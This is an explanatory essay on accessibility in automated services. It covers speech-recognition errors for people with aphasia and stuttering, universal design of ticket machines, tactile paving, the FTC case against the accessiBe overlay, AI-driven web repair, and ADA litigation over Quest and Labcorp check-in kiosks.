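People with aphasia have difficulty producing or understanding language, often after a stroke. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier word error rates of 20% to 60% for their speech, with a mean of 38%. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) describes Kollapally and Akers's 2025 comparison of four speech recognisers. The best had a median word error rate of about 21%, but all four produced too few verbs. Leaving out a verb can lose the speaker's request even when most of the words are right, as when "cancel my appointment" is transcribed as "my appointment".

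For people who stutter, a speech recogniser's error rate depends on what the transcript is meant to contain. If someone says "I I want to uhmm go", a verbatim transcript keeps every word and sound, while an intended transcript reads "I want to go". *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 recognisers on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter, once against each kind of transcript.

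| Recogniser | Error rate, intended transcript | Rank | Error rate, verbatim transcript | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |

Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already produced, which tends to remove repetitions. NVIDIA CTC relies more on the sound at each moment and keeps more repetitions. This makes it the best of the 11 systems for a therapist who needs to know which syllables a patient repeats, but it would rank fifth in a test that used only transcripts of what speakers intended to say.

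*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa et al., 2026) reports a survey of 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The people who stutter favoured intended transcripts for communication, and the pathologists favoured verbatim ones for assessment. This suggests that the type of transcript should depend on its purpose, but some people who stutter object to having the choice made for them. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel et al., 2026) cites research in which fluent transcripts reinforced the idea that speech ought to be fluent and erased the speaker's identity as a person who stutters. People in the stuttering community wanted more control over whether their repetitions stayed in. In another study it cites, people with aphasia preferred the cleanest transcript possible.

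The disagreement is partly about what speech technology is for. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), which proposes a recognition system for people who stutter, cites evidence that they might use voice technology more if it were more accurate. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise software that corrects dysfluent speech for treating disability as a defect and making non-disabled people's speech the standard. Both concerns are compatible with letting speakers choose whether their speech is transcribed verbatim, and *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) describes a way to let users switch on verbatim output.

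Even a verbatim transcript depends on who writes it. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) examined a widely used collection of podcast clips labelled to show where people stutter. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, agreement among the labellers was only 0.11 on whether a sound was prolonged and 0.25 on whether the speaker was blocked, or stuck on a word. When researchers who stutter later checked 2,621 of the clips, they changed the labels on more than a quarter. In the study's workshops, people who stutter used cues such as a change in breathing to tell one kind of stuttering from another, but they and the clinicians still often disagreed. Some of the errors attributed to a speech recogniser in tests may therefore reflect disagreement about what the person said.

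### Preserved meaning and invented text

Word error rate gives every mistake the same weight. If a patient says "medicine", transcribing it as "medication" counts as much as transcribing it as "celebration". Other scores use a language model to estimate how close the transcript's meaning is to what the speaker said.

Transcripts of dysarthric speech with many word errors seldom scored well on meaning either. Across Alsayegh and Masood's eight systems, 1,857 transcripts had an error rate of 50% or more, and only 23 of them kept a high score on BERTScore, a common measure of meaning. Meaning scores can also be high when the transcript is wrong. In Toyin and colleagues' comparison of 11 recognisers, "you're a bully" was transcribed as "your your bullet" and still scored 0.84 out of 1. "To callier center" became "to calgary center" and scored 0.86, although the destination was wrong.

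Some recognisers also write things that nobody said. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that this happened more often to people with aphasia, and that some of the invented text was degrading, threatening or violent. Teleki and colleagues, who include Koenecke, report that research in 2025 found a similar problem for people who stutter. The problem appeared again in 2026, when *Beyond Word Error Rate* compared nine dictation setups. Whisper-1, the most accurate for English, wrote text for every clip that contained no speech. This could be a particular problem for people who fall silent for long stretches during a stuttering block.

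The usual scoring rules hide the worst transcription errors. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word utterance. They capped each error rate at 100%, so this transcript scored the same as a blank one. The cap stops one extremely long transcript from distorting the average, but invented text then needs a separate measure.

As a measure of invented text, Moure and colleagues reported the share of transcripts with an uncapped error rate above 100%. Without clinical information, the share ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral-Small to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3, which often added a phrase introducing the transcript. The measure catches rambling but misses short, plausible inventions such as "The soldiers have lost", which had an error rate of 57%.

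Teleki and colleagues want developers to report how often a system invents text and how often the invention is harmful. They also want studies of how errors affect people in daily life. In one experiment they cite, by Wenzel and colleagues, 108 people used voice assistants. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) reports that frequent errors lowered self-esteem among Black participants but not white ones. In another study Teleki and colleagues cite, faulty transcripts made people think less of both the speaker and what the speaker had said. A job applicant could be judged this way without ever seeing the transcript. Teleki and colleagues' position paper leaves it to research with the people affected to determine which errors do the most harm.

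### From transcripts to completed tasks

In a 2023 study by Lea and colleagues of people who stutter, the word error rate was 19.8%, and it reached 49% for severe stuttering. The truncation rate, which measures how often the system cut speakers off, was 23.8%. Someone who is cut off partway through a request has to start again, even if the system transcribed the first part accurately.

A system can also transcribe nothing. When Moure and colleagues added clinical information to the prompt, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe 52% of the recorded commands to digital assistants, responding as if they were addressed to it. Delay is another obstacle. People usually answer each other within about half a second, but the fastest service in Alsayegh and Masood's test typically took 1.6 seconds and the slowest took 13.

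The railway would learn more by asking people with each kind of speech impairment to buy a particular ticket by voice. It could record whether they got the right one, how many attempts they needed and whether they would use the machine again. Clerks misunderstand people too, so the railway should run the same test at the ticket office.

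## Redesigning the service so that fewer people are shut out

Redesign comes before weighing one group's losses against another's, because nobody needs to weigh a loss that the designers can remove. For example, if people with tremors can't use a railway's touchscreen and people with unclear speech can't use its microphone, the railway could fit a keypad with large, firm buttons that many people in both groups could use. Redesign is also cheaper early on, when it means changing a drawing rather than a thousand installed machines.

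Redesign takes time, though, and the people who would gain from the service, such as blind taxi passengers, go without it in the meantime.

### The seven principles

Universal design means designing a product so that as many people as possible can use it without special adaptation. The architect Ron Mace and nine colleagues set out its best-known version, a list of seven principles, in *The Principles of Universal Design* (Connell, Jones and colleagues, 1997). The table applies each principle to a ticket machine and suggests a test for it.

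| Principle | What it asks of the machine | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable use | The same way to buy a ticket for everyone, or an equivalent one, with equal privacy and safety | Compare success rates, prices and waits across groups |
| Flexibility in use | A choice of methods, for either hand and at the customer's own pace | Ask people to buy a ticket by each method, with no time limit |
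| Simple and intuitive use | No needless steps, and clear prompts | Count first-time users who finish without help |
| Perceptible information | Essential information in pictures, speech and touch | Check every message in every form, and measure the contrast |
| Tolerance for error | Warnings, and an easy way back from a mistake | Start people on the wrong ticket and count those who recover |
| Low physical effort | Little force, repetition or holding | Measure the force on each button and count the presses |
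| Size and space for approach and use | Controls that people can see and reach seated or standing, with room for a wheelchair or a helper | Measure heights, reach and floor space |

A technician with a tape measure and a force gauge can check most of the principles' requirements for effort and space. Simplicity and tolerance for error have to be tested with real customers. Equitable use is the hardest to test because designers must also avoid stigmatising anyone, and only the customers know whether a special button embarrasses them.

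The principles set no thresholds. They specify only "adequate" contrast and "reasonable" force, so two companies with very different machines could both say they comply. They also give designers no rule for a feature that helps one user and hinders another.

### Technical standards and designs that adapt

The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are much more exact. *A11YRepair* (2026) counts 86 criteria and 595 techniques for meeting them. For example, a button's outline must have a contrast ratio of at least 3 to 1 with its background, and a touch target should normally measure at least 24 by 24 pixels. Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA, and laws and contracts usually require AA, which includes everything in A. The European standard EN 301 549 adopts WCAG criteria for websites and adds requirements for hardware, including self-service machines.

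Exact criteria are easier to enforce than principles, but a service can meet them all and still be unusable for some people. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Power and colleagues that WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems blind people met on websites. Most sites don't even meet the criteria. The paper also cites a 2026 survey that detected WCAG failures on 95.9% of the million most popular home pages, with an average of 56 errors a page.

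Other designers start from the individual and have the system adapt to each person's abilities. Richards and Hanson argued for converting web pages before they reach the reader. A ticket machine could similarly allow more time after it registers several slow or repeated touches. This helps people whose needs don't match those of any group the designers had in mind. But the machine must guess what a customer can do, or the customer must disclose it, and a wrong guess may make the machine harder to use. A company can combine all three approaches, using the standards as a minimum, the principles to find barriers the standards miss, and adaptation for people whom the common design still doesn't suit.

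### Curb ramps and textured paving

Curb ramps are the usual example of universal design. Cities built them for wheelchair users, and DO-IT, a University of Washington programme, points out that skateboarders, delivery workers and parents with strollers use them too. But blind pedestrians had relied on feeling the curb's drop with a cane to know where the sidewalk ended. Guide dogs also use curbs to decide where to stop, according to Transport Scotland's *Perspectives of disabled street users on inclusive physical design*.

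By 1991, specialists who worked with blind people were arguing about whether ramps needed a warning surface, though neither side had data. Dona Sauerburger, who teaches blind people to travel independently, recalls the dispute in *This Mattered to Me*. Opponents found the warnings humiliating because they implied that blind people could not travel safely. They were sure that good training was enough, while supporters were just as sure that even well-trained people failed to notice the street where there was a ramp.

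Bentzen and Barlow (1995), in *Impact of Curb Ramps on the Safety of Persons Who Are Blind*, tested on real streets whether people using long canes could detect the street at a curb ramp. They let people approach each corner as they normally would, because guiding them directly onto the ramps would have removed cues that people pick up well before the curb. On 39% of 557 approaches to unfamiliar streets, people failed to detect the street and stop before entering it. Detection depended heavily on the angle of the slope and on how abruptly the ramp began. Presumably the gentle, gradual ramps that suit wheelchairs best are also the hardest to feel underfoot.

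The remedy was a patch of paving with rows of raised bumps, called blister paving in Britain and a detectable warning surface in the United States. The National Academies' *Research Roadmap* (2024), a review for American transit agencies, reports that blind people stopped in time on about 90% of approaches when the patch was around 24 inches deep. People stepped over shorter patches. The 90% figure comes from different experiments than Bentzen and Barlow's, some of them about railway platforms, so comparing the two results does not show how much the bumps help. A patch in a strongly contrasting colour can also help people with some sight. In one study, 50 people with low vision could not reliably see where an unmarked sidewalk ended, but more than 90% could see such a patch from eight feet away.

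People also have to know what the bumps mean. In *Accessible Public Realm*, Jones, Sharp and colleagues (2020) surveyed 172 blind and partially sighted people in Britain. They found that 76% correctly understood blister paving, but only 49% understood corduroy paving, whose ridges warn of hazards such as stairs.

#### What the bumps do to wheelchair users

The UK Department for Transport's *Guidance on the Use of Tactile Paving Surfaces* (2021) acknowledges that research found the paving had negative effects on wheelchair users and people who have difficulty walking. It advises builders to use the least paving that will still work for blind people. Several American studies found minimal effects from bumps or bars up to about 5 mm high, even on a ramp. In a London trial, however, only 60% of participants with mobility impairments rated a strip of 5 mm bars as easy to cross.

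The American researchers mostly measured effort, slipping, stability and whether wheels or cane tips got stuck. Those measures show whether a person can cross the paving safely once, but they would not show the pain that someone with arthritis feels after crossing ten patches on the way to work.

Lowering the bumps isn't a good solution because blind pedestrians might not detect them. The Department for Transport puts the standard height at 5 mm and says that bumps worn to below 3 mm are probably almost impossible to detect. Jones and colleagues suggested further research on separate provision for wheelchair users and blind people within the same crossing. Transport Scotland's *Summary of "The Accessible Public Realm"* reports a related request for sidewalks wide enough for people to go around the paving. Any gap left in the paving for wheels would have to be somewhere that blind pedestrians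 don't walk, since a cane user who went through it would have no warning.

Thirty years after Bentzen and Barlow's study, cities still remove the curb edge. Some now extend the sidewalk across side streets at the same level, which gives wheelchair users a flat route. The *Guide Dogs NSW ACT and City of Sydney Focus Group Report* (2025) found that these continuous footpaths can blend into the road, so blind people risk walking into traffic. Many now avoid parts of the city because of its new street designs.

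### When access needs conflict

Wheelchair users need a level way onto the sidewalk, and blind pedestrians need to know where the street begins. A design can meet both needs, but engineers who removed the curb for wheelchair users also removed the cue that blind pedestrians used to find the street. Removing taxi drivers can create a similar problem, since some drivers refuse blind passengers but many lift folding wheelchairs into the trunk. Before designers remove any part of a service, they should list what each group gets from it, including uses that nobody planned.

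Some needs clash more directly. A compromise on curb height fails both blind people and wheelchair users, because blind people cannot reliably detect curbs lower than about 60 mm, and even those lower curbs are an obstacle to wheelchairs. A bright screen helps many people with low vision but hurts people whose eyes are sensitive to light. Designers can separate the needs by place, as with a smooth route beside tactile bumps, or let each person choose, as with a brightness control. A kiosk that speaks aloud helps a blind patient but may reveal to the whole waiting room why they came, which a headphone socket prevents.

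A narrow, busy crossing may have no room for a smooth route. The city then has to decide how much discomfort for wheelchair users is acceptable to keep blind people out of the traffic.

### Four kinds of redesign

It makes sense to try the options in the order below, because each asks more of the disabled customer than the one before it.

| Redesign | Main cost | Typical failure | Sign of the failure |
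|---|---|---|---|
| One design for all | Research and design before launch, or expensive rebuilding afterwards | People with rare or combined impairments still cannot use it | The same people fail on every attempt |
| Several input and output modes | Building each mode and testing it after every update | One step works in only one mode | Customers using the other modes give up at the same step |
| Personal settings | Software, and help for people setting it up | People cannot find the setting or switch it on | Far fewer people use it than need it |
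| A fallback channel | Staff or vehicles, for as long as the service runs | Long waits, short hours or higher prices | Waits grow, and people stop asking |

A single design for everyone is simplest for customers, because they don't have to explain themselves or learn a special procedure. An automatic door, for example, works for someone in a wheelchair and for someone carrying boxes. A single design is harder to achieve when a machine must exchange information with customers, some of whom can't see, hear, speak or press a button.

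Several modes overcome that problem only if different people fail at each one. Suppose that the touchscreen defeats 50% of people with tremors and voice control defeats 30%. If the failures are unrelated, both modes defeat 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. If everyone whom voice control defeats also struggles with the screen, both defeat 30%. In general, when two modes fail for shares a and b of a group, the share that can use neither lies between

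max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

which here means anywhere from zero to 30%. The railway cannot find the answer by testing the screen with one set of people and the microphone with another. It has to test both modes with the same people. Parkinson's disease can affect both hands and speech, so the true figure may well be towards the top of the range.

Every mode must also work from start to finish. If a ticket machine takes a spoken order but then requires customers to enter a card number on the touchscreen, nobody can buy a ticket by voice alone.

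Personal settings are useful where customers have opposite needs, such as for brightness or the speed of speech. But customers often can't switch a setting on without the ability they lack. For example, a blind customer can't see an on-screen button that starts the speech output. A hidden gesture has a similar weakness if nobody tells customers about it, and the three-finger swipe for blind patients on Quest Diagnostics' check-in kiosks became part of a court case. The railway could reduce the problem by storing customers' preferences on their travel cards, so that they choose them once, at home or with help.

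A fallback channel serves people whom every automated version fails, and it is usually the quickest thing to provide. But it is expensive to run, and its cost per customer rises as the machine improves and more people switch. Suppose a staffed ticket desk costs $200 a day and serves 100 people, or $2 each. If 90 of them switch to the machine, the desk still costs $200 a day but serves only ten people, at $20 each. The manager sees the tenfold rise in cost per customer and cuts the desk's hours, even though the ten people still using it are the ones who most need it.

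### Whether a separate service becomes a worse one

A company quickly notices a fault in its main product because most of its customers complain, but it can neglect a service for a few people for years. Many disabled people distrust separate provision for reasons like this. Connell and colleagues ask designers to provide the same means of use for everyone, "identical whenever possible; equivalent when not", and to avoid segregating anyone. Waymo's arrangements for wheelchair users in Las Vegas amount to three cab companies' telephone numbers, a separate service that is plainly not equivalent to summoning a car in an app.

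No single design fits everybody. One that works for most people can still fail deafblind patients at a kiosk or Jutta Treviranus's friend, who travels backwards in her wheelchair. Some people also prefer to deal with a person. If a company refuses on principle to run a separate service, people who can't use its main one have no service at all.

The objection and the reply are both right, because the objection concerns what companies do with a separate service once it exists and the reply concerns whether some people need one. An operator can meet much of the objection by opening the separate service to everyone, since a ticket desk that also serves tourists and people with complicated tickets has more customers to defend it. The operator should also hold the desk to the same prices, hours and waiting times as the machine, because otherwise its customers get a worse service.

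### Website add-ons and the case against accessiBe

Some companies try to avoid redesign by adding a layer of software to their existing service. Accessibility overlays, for example, change a web page while someone is visiting it but leave the underlying code as it was. The best known is accessiBe's accessWidget. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, described the company's promises in its *Complaint*. AccessiBe claimed that one line of code would make a site meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, and that AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours. The price was $490 a year for a site with fewer than 1,000 pages.

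People who use screen readers, which turn a page into speech, were among those with the most to lose from a bad repair. Screen readers depend on labels in the page's code, and someone who cannot see the page has no easy way to notice a wrong label. On sites with accessWidget, the FTC found a picture of filet mignon labelled "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and a five-star rating that a screen reader announced as a "previous" button. Some search boxes and booking forms trapped people navigating by keyboard. Even when the add-on worked, it did not cover checkout pages on another company's website, so a customer might fill a basket and be unable to pay. According to the complaint, accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly every site they checked.

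The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had paid for reviews that looked independent, and had hired a marketing company to push users' criticisms down Google's results. In January 2025 the FTC announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order, issued after public comment, bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make any website meet WCAG unless it has evidence. Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* adds that the order lasts 20 years and requires yearly compliance reports.

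LFLegal (2025), a disability-rights lawyer's website, welcomed the action and called the overlay a "thorn in the side". In *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (2025), the accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli dismissed the $1 million payment as "the cost of doing business". The company had advertised that about 168,000 businesses trusted it, and the payment comes to roughly $6 for each. The FTC may use the money to refund consumers, but the order does not require anyone to repair the websites.

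### Can AI make the repairs?

Newer systems use language models to rewrite a page's code, which could repair the site itself. *AccessGuru* (2025) combined ordinary checking software with a language model. On 55 accessibility faults, its corrections were on average 77% similar to those human developers made. Similarity is only an indirect measure of whether a correction works, because a correction can work without matching the developer's, and one that differs by a single word can be misleading.

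Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, had the model Kimi K2.5 repair 308 web pages and checked the results with the program Axe-Core. The repairs reduced faults on 80% of the pages, and the average number of faults per page fell from about four to 1.7. Only about a quarter of the pages had no faults afterward. Around 30% of the repairs changed the structure of the page, and some created new faults, such as hiding a section from screen readers while leaving its buttons active. Letting the model check and retry its work raised the cost from 1.6 to 2.4 cents a page without improving the results.

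The checker may partly explain the low rate of complete repairs. In the same study, Axe-Core's reported precision and recall imply that it also flagged about nine in ten of the pages that people had corrected by hand. Some of those pages may still have had faults, but a remaining warning does not prove that the AI failed. Newer models may also do better.

Repairs cost a cent or two a page, so cost is no longer much of an excuse for leaving a site unrepaired. The greater risk is that a repair causes damage nobody notices. Wanscher and colleagues built a browser extension that let users restyle any site without its owner's help, using AI models small enough to run on a home computer. They tested it on ten sites with many faults and ten that were already accessible. In 100 trials with the five models that produced usable code, 24 improved a site and 20 made one worse. New faults were, if anything,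 more common on the accessible sites. The models tended to improve the lettering while damaging properties that depend on how the page looks, such as contrast. Such a change could help a reader with dyslexia but shut out one with low vision.

Wanscher and colleagues then added a check that accepts a change only if the number of detected faults falls. It found all 57 faults they had planted in test pages and rejected all 126 deliberately harmful changes, so software can block damage it can detect. But a check based only on the total would accept a change that removed two faults affecting dyslexic readers and added one affecting people with low vision. A safer rule would reject any change that raised the count for either group. Even that rule would miss the filet mignon labelled as bread if the software checked only that the picture had a label, so people who use screen readers still need to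 test the repaired page.

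## What disability law permits: the check-in kiosk cases

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) leaves an operator little room to defend a barrier by arguing that its service still does more good than harm. Courts compare what disabled customers get with what other customers get, and the act does not list benefits to other people as a defence. But the act may require less than disabled people hope for. In a long-running case about check-in kiosks, the courts let a company keep machines that blind patients could not fully use, as long as those patients had a reliable way to call for help.

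### How Quest's kiosks left out blind patients

Quest Diagnostics collects blood and other samples at more than 2,000 centres in the United States. Most have no receptionist, and the phlebotomists who draw blood come into the waiting room between patients to call the next one. Patients used to sign in on a paper sheet, but in April 2016 Quest decided to replace it with iPads mounted on posts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2023), the company wanted to cut paperwork, shorten waits, answer privacy complaints about the sheet and show patients their place in the queue. It also hoped to see more patients without hiring more phlebotomists.

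Quest considered disabled people when it designed the kiosks, putting the controls within reach of someone in a wheelchair and making sure that a blind person's cane would detect the post. But the kiosks had no speech output or tactile markings, and the help button was on the touchscreen. Quest chose a model without a headphone jack, although it could have bought a version with audio and a member of the design team suggested that audio might help patients with poor sight.

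Quest responded quickly to some complaints. After non-native English speakers complained, it added 22 languages within six months and seven more later. It also enlarged the text and buttons. Blind patients waited much longer for a change. About 45 blind or visually impaired patients gave negative or mixed feedback, 50 blind people reported difficulties in a survey, and staff failed to log some other complaints. In December 2018 the American Council of the Blind wrote to Quest about the missing features, and it later asked for a screen reader and a bell or an accessible help button. An internal email from 2019 acknowledged that the best solution seemed to be a person who could offer help, but that this was "not a reality for our locations".

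In June 2019, Julian Vargas, who is blind, went to a Quest centre in Sherman Oaks, California. He felt his way around the waiting room looking for a window or a bell, which he found humiliating, and called "hello" several times. After 10 to 15 minutes a phlebotomist came out and directed him to the kiosk. When he told her he couldn't use it, she asked him to wait while she saw another patient. About five minutes later she returned and asked for his name, address and insurance details so she could enter them herself.

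Vargas and another visually impaired person sued that September, and the council joined the case in 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc*. Quest then added the "three-finger swipe". A patient who swipes three fingers across the screen in any direction hears a confirmation and receives a number. The kiosk alerts staff that a visually impaired patient has arrived and places the patient near the top of the queue. Waiting-room televisions play a message explaining the gesture.

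Quest said all its kiosks had the swipe by August 2020, but the message was not playing on all its televisions until January 2021. When Vargas returned in June 2021, he caught only the end of the message and waited eight to ten minutes to hear it again. The swipe then worked. The kiosk gave an estimated wait of about three minutes, but he waited 17.

The plaintiffs also sent an investigator to centres in California, New York and Connecticut. At some of them the swipe did nothing, and at others it worked but he never heard the message explaining it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc* (2025) describes an expert who found technical difficulties at all 24 centres he visited, many of which prevented check-in. The trial judge, however, found that the swipe worked as intended at some locations, including most of the open ones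 in Connecticut, though she still called it a "spotty fix". Phlebotomists could also switch off the bell that signalled arrivals. A former employee testified that Quest had quotas and incentives for the number of patients seen per hour, which gave staff a reason not to spend time helping people check in.

### A like experience, not an identical one

Judge Dolly Gee ruled in September 2023 that Quest had violated the ADA. The plaintiffs had not shown that any blind patient went without a blood test, but Gee held that the ADA guarantees more than bare access. She relied on an earlier case in which Disneyland had refused to let a woman with muscular dystrophy use a Segway, a scooter that people ride standing up. The court in that case assumed the woman could have toured the park in a wheelchair, but still held that Disney had to take reasonable steps to give disabled guests "a like experience"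 to that of other guests, which included sparing her pain and letting her talk to people at eye level.

At Quest, sighted patients could announce their arrival at once, enter their details privately and see how long they would have to wait. Vargas had no way to tell staff he had arrived. Gee accepted that a brief, accidental delay does not break the law, and cited a case in which a hotel took an hour to correct a disabled guest's room. But Quest had expected blind patients to wait. A 2017 email put the wait at 10 or 15 minutes in a small centre, because "you can't leave a needle in someone's arm". Its author testified that this was a worst case and that a sighted patient might have to wait as long.

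The ADA requires a different comparison from an assessment of gains and losses. A Quest witness pointed out that some patients had needed help with the paper sheet too, so the kiosks may have left blind patients roughly where they were before. But Gee compared blind patients with sighted patients using the same centres, not with blind patients who had used the paper sheet. A company can therefore break the law by improving a service for everyone except one group.

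She ordered a modest remedy. Quest had to make reasonable efforts to provide a working swipe wherever the kiosk was the main way to check in, and had to play the message at least every five minutes. She did not require Quest to make kiosks that blind people could use without help, but until it did, staff could not be able to turn off the bell. Quest also had to train staff not to ask for personal details in front of other patients, and the plaintiffs' representatives could inspect centres for two years. Vargas received $4,000 under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act for his first visit and nothing for his second, when the swipe had worked.

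Both sides appealed, and in February 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the whole judgment. Quest argued that Gee had demanded an identical experience by expecting blind patients to be able to check in immediately. The appeals court disagreed because Gee had said that a "reliable method of quickly and easily summoning a phlebotomist" would be enough. The plaintiffs wanted a broader order but did not contest Gee's conclusion that the ADA did not require independently usable kiosks, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide that point. Its ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

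There is a good argument that summoning staff is not enough. Federal regulations require aids to protect a disabled person's "privacy and independence". The Justice Department's *Julian Vargas and American Council of the Blind v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical*, a summary of its 2021 filing in the case, says that a company must communicate effectively about the services it offers through a kiosk. A patient who has to dictate insurance details to a phlebotomist can still get the blood test, but has little independence. Gee's order about personal details protects privacy better than independence. Vargas and the council did not pursue this point on appeal, but a future plaintiff could raise it.

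### Labcorp and the patients who may not have been harmed

Vargas also sued Labcorp, a rival chain, over similar kiosks. Labcorp's *Appendix* (2024), a collection of rulings that the company filed with the Supreme Court, shows that about 1,850 of its roughly 2,000 centres had them. Labcorp received two bids to supply the kiosks and turned down the one that offered ADA-compliant models. The company says that whenever the kiosks are on, at least one employee at each centre can check patients in at the front desk.

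The trial court let the case proceed on behalf of a nationwide class of blind patients, who wanted Labcorp to change the kiosks, and a California class, who wanted damages. Labcorp objected that blind people prefer different kinds of help, so no single order could suit them all. In February 2024 the Ninth Circuit replied that the kiosks had shut out every member of the class, whatever their preferences. Even someone who would rather speak to a receptionist would gain from having a choice.

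The claim for damages was harder to resolve because some people in the Californian class may not have been harmed. The Ninth Circuit said this possibility did not prevent a class action at that stage. A year later, in the Quest case, it upheld Gee's refusal to create a similar class for damages. Each blind patient would have had to prove an injury, since some might have checked in without difficulty because a phlebotomist was in the waiting room or they had a companion. The two outcomes are compatible because appeals courts give trial judges considerable discretion over class actions.

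Both disputes reflect the difference between showing that a barrier exists and showing whom it harmed. To win an order to change the kiosks, the plaintiffs had to show that blind patients as a group faced a barrier, but to win damages for each person, they also have to identify the patients it harmed.

The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can approve a class for damages when some of its members were not injured. The Arc, a disability organisation, thought the case would determine whether class actions remained a workable way to enforce the ADA. SCOTUSblog's *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis* records that the court dismissed the appeal on 5 June 2025 by eight votes to one, without answering the question. Howe explains in *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards* that the trial court had approved two different definitions of the class at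 different times. At oral argument, it became fairly clear that the case did not really present the question the justices had agreed to decide.

The case returned to the trial court with both classes intact, according to *Kiosk Accessibility* (Law Office of Lainey Feingold, 2018, updated since). But the Ninth Circuit has since made damages harder to win. Beisner, Parasharami and colleagues (2026) describe its ruling in *The Class Action Chronicle*. The case, *Healy v. Milliman*, was about a firm that sent a life insurer another person's medical records. If a defendant asks for judgment before trial, a damages class now needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that every member was injured. The evidence can be circumstantial, so blind patients might, for example, rely on records of their visits and proof that nobody was at the desk.

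*Healy* does not impose the same requirement on people who want only a change to the kiosks. Beisner and colleagues, whose firm's newsletter advises companies on defending class actions, argue that *Healy*'s logic also helps companies stop a damages class before a court approves it, though the court in that case did not decide the issue.

### Whether another group's gain is a defence

Three Supreme Court cases bear on whether Quest could have defended its kiosks by showing that they helped wheelchair users and people who speak little English more than they hindered blind patients. None of the cases concerned an automated service.

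*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is the closest case. Connecticut made state employees who wanted to become supervisors pass a written test. Black candidates failed it more often than white candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed the test | 54% | 80% |
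| Won promotion | 23% | 14% |

The state argued that the final figures made up for the effect of the test. The court rejected this by five votes to four. It held that the law protected each employee's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had eliminated. The dissenters thought that a claim based on group statistics should fail when the group does well overall.

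The majority's reasoning in *Teal* fits a kiosk well, because a good average for disabled patients does not help someone who cannot get past the first screen. But *Teal* concerned race and interpreted an employment law, and even there the employer could defend the test by showing that it was relevant to the job.

The ADA's wording leads to much the same result, because under it "no individual with a disability" may be excluded for lack of an aid. Quest made a related argument on appeal, that Gee should have examined the effect of its policy on blind patients as a whole, some of whom had been in and out within minutes. The Ninth Circuit held that testimony from six class members, complaints from 29 visually impaired people and evidence about how the centres worked were enough to justify company-wide changes.

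*Traynor v. Turnage* (1988) looks more helpful to an operator. Veterans had ten years after leaving the forces to use their education benefits, and Congress allowed more time for those held back by a disability, unless the disability resulted from "willful misconduct". The government treated most alcoholism as willful misconduct. Two recovering alcoholics sued under the Rehabilitation Act, an older disability law that covers federal programmes. The court ruled against them by four votes to three and said that a benefit for one category of disabled people need not extend to every other category.

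The rule in *Traynor* protects a company that offers special help to one group. For example, Waymo can let blind passengers make a car play a melody without creating an equivalent feature for everyone else. But the rule doesn't imply that a company can exclude a disabled group from its ordinary service. Quest offered check-in to all its patients, and the blind plaintiffs wanted what sighted people already had, not an extra benefit reserved for wheelchair users. *Traynor* also relied heavily on Congress having written the misconduct rule itself.

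In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), Georgia had kept two women with mental disabilities in a psychiatric hospital after the professionals treating them concluded that they could live in the community. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, said that the court had never treated differences between members of the same protected class as discrimination. The majority disagreed, holding that unjustified isolation in an institution is discrimination. A company therefore cannot escape a claim merely because the people it treated better were also disabled. But the case concerned public services and segregation, and it did not establish a general right to equal treatment between disabled groups.

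Four of the justices in *Olmstead* allowed one group's needs to count against another's. They thought a state could resist moving particular patients immediately if doing so would be unfair to the many other people with mental disabilities who depended on the same resources. But they were considering a government that had to divide a limited budget among people it was responsible for. A private company whose machine suits some disabled customers better than others would find it hard to claim the same latitude.

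None of these cases gives wheelchair users a right to board a robotaxi. The operator could not defeat their claim just by pointing out that it serves blind passengers. But they would first have to show that the operator had breached a duty, and the ADA does not require it to buy cars with ramps. The federal suits against Uber and Lyft fit the act more easily because they concern passengers whom drivers could have carried in their existing cars.

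### Reasonable modification and undue burden

The ADA accounts for costs mainly through the effect a change would have on the business. It imposes two duties that matter for kiosks. A company must make reasonable modifications to its policies or practices when disabled people need them to use its service. It must also provide auxiliary aids, such as a screen reader or a person who reads aloud, when people need them for effective communication.

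The company can refuse a change under either duty if it would fundamentally alter the nature of the service. It can also refuse an auxiliary aid that would impose an undue burden, meaning significant difficulty or expense. Federal rules then require it to provide another effective aid if one exists.

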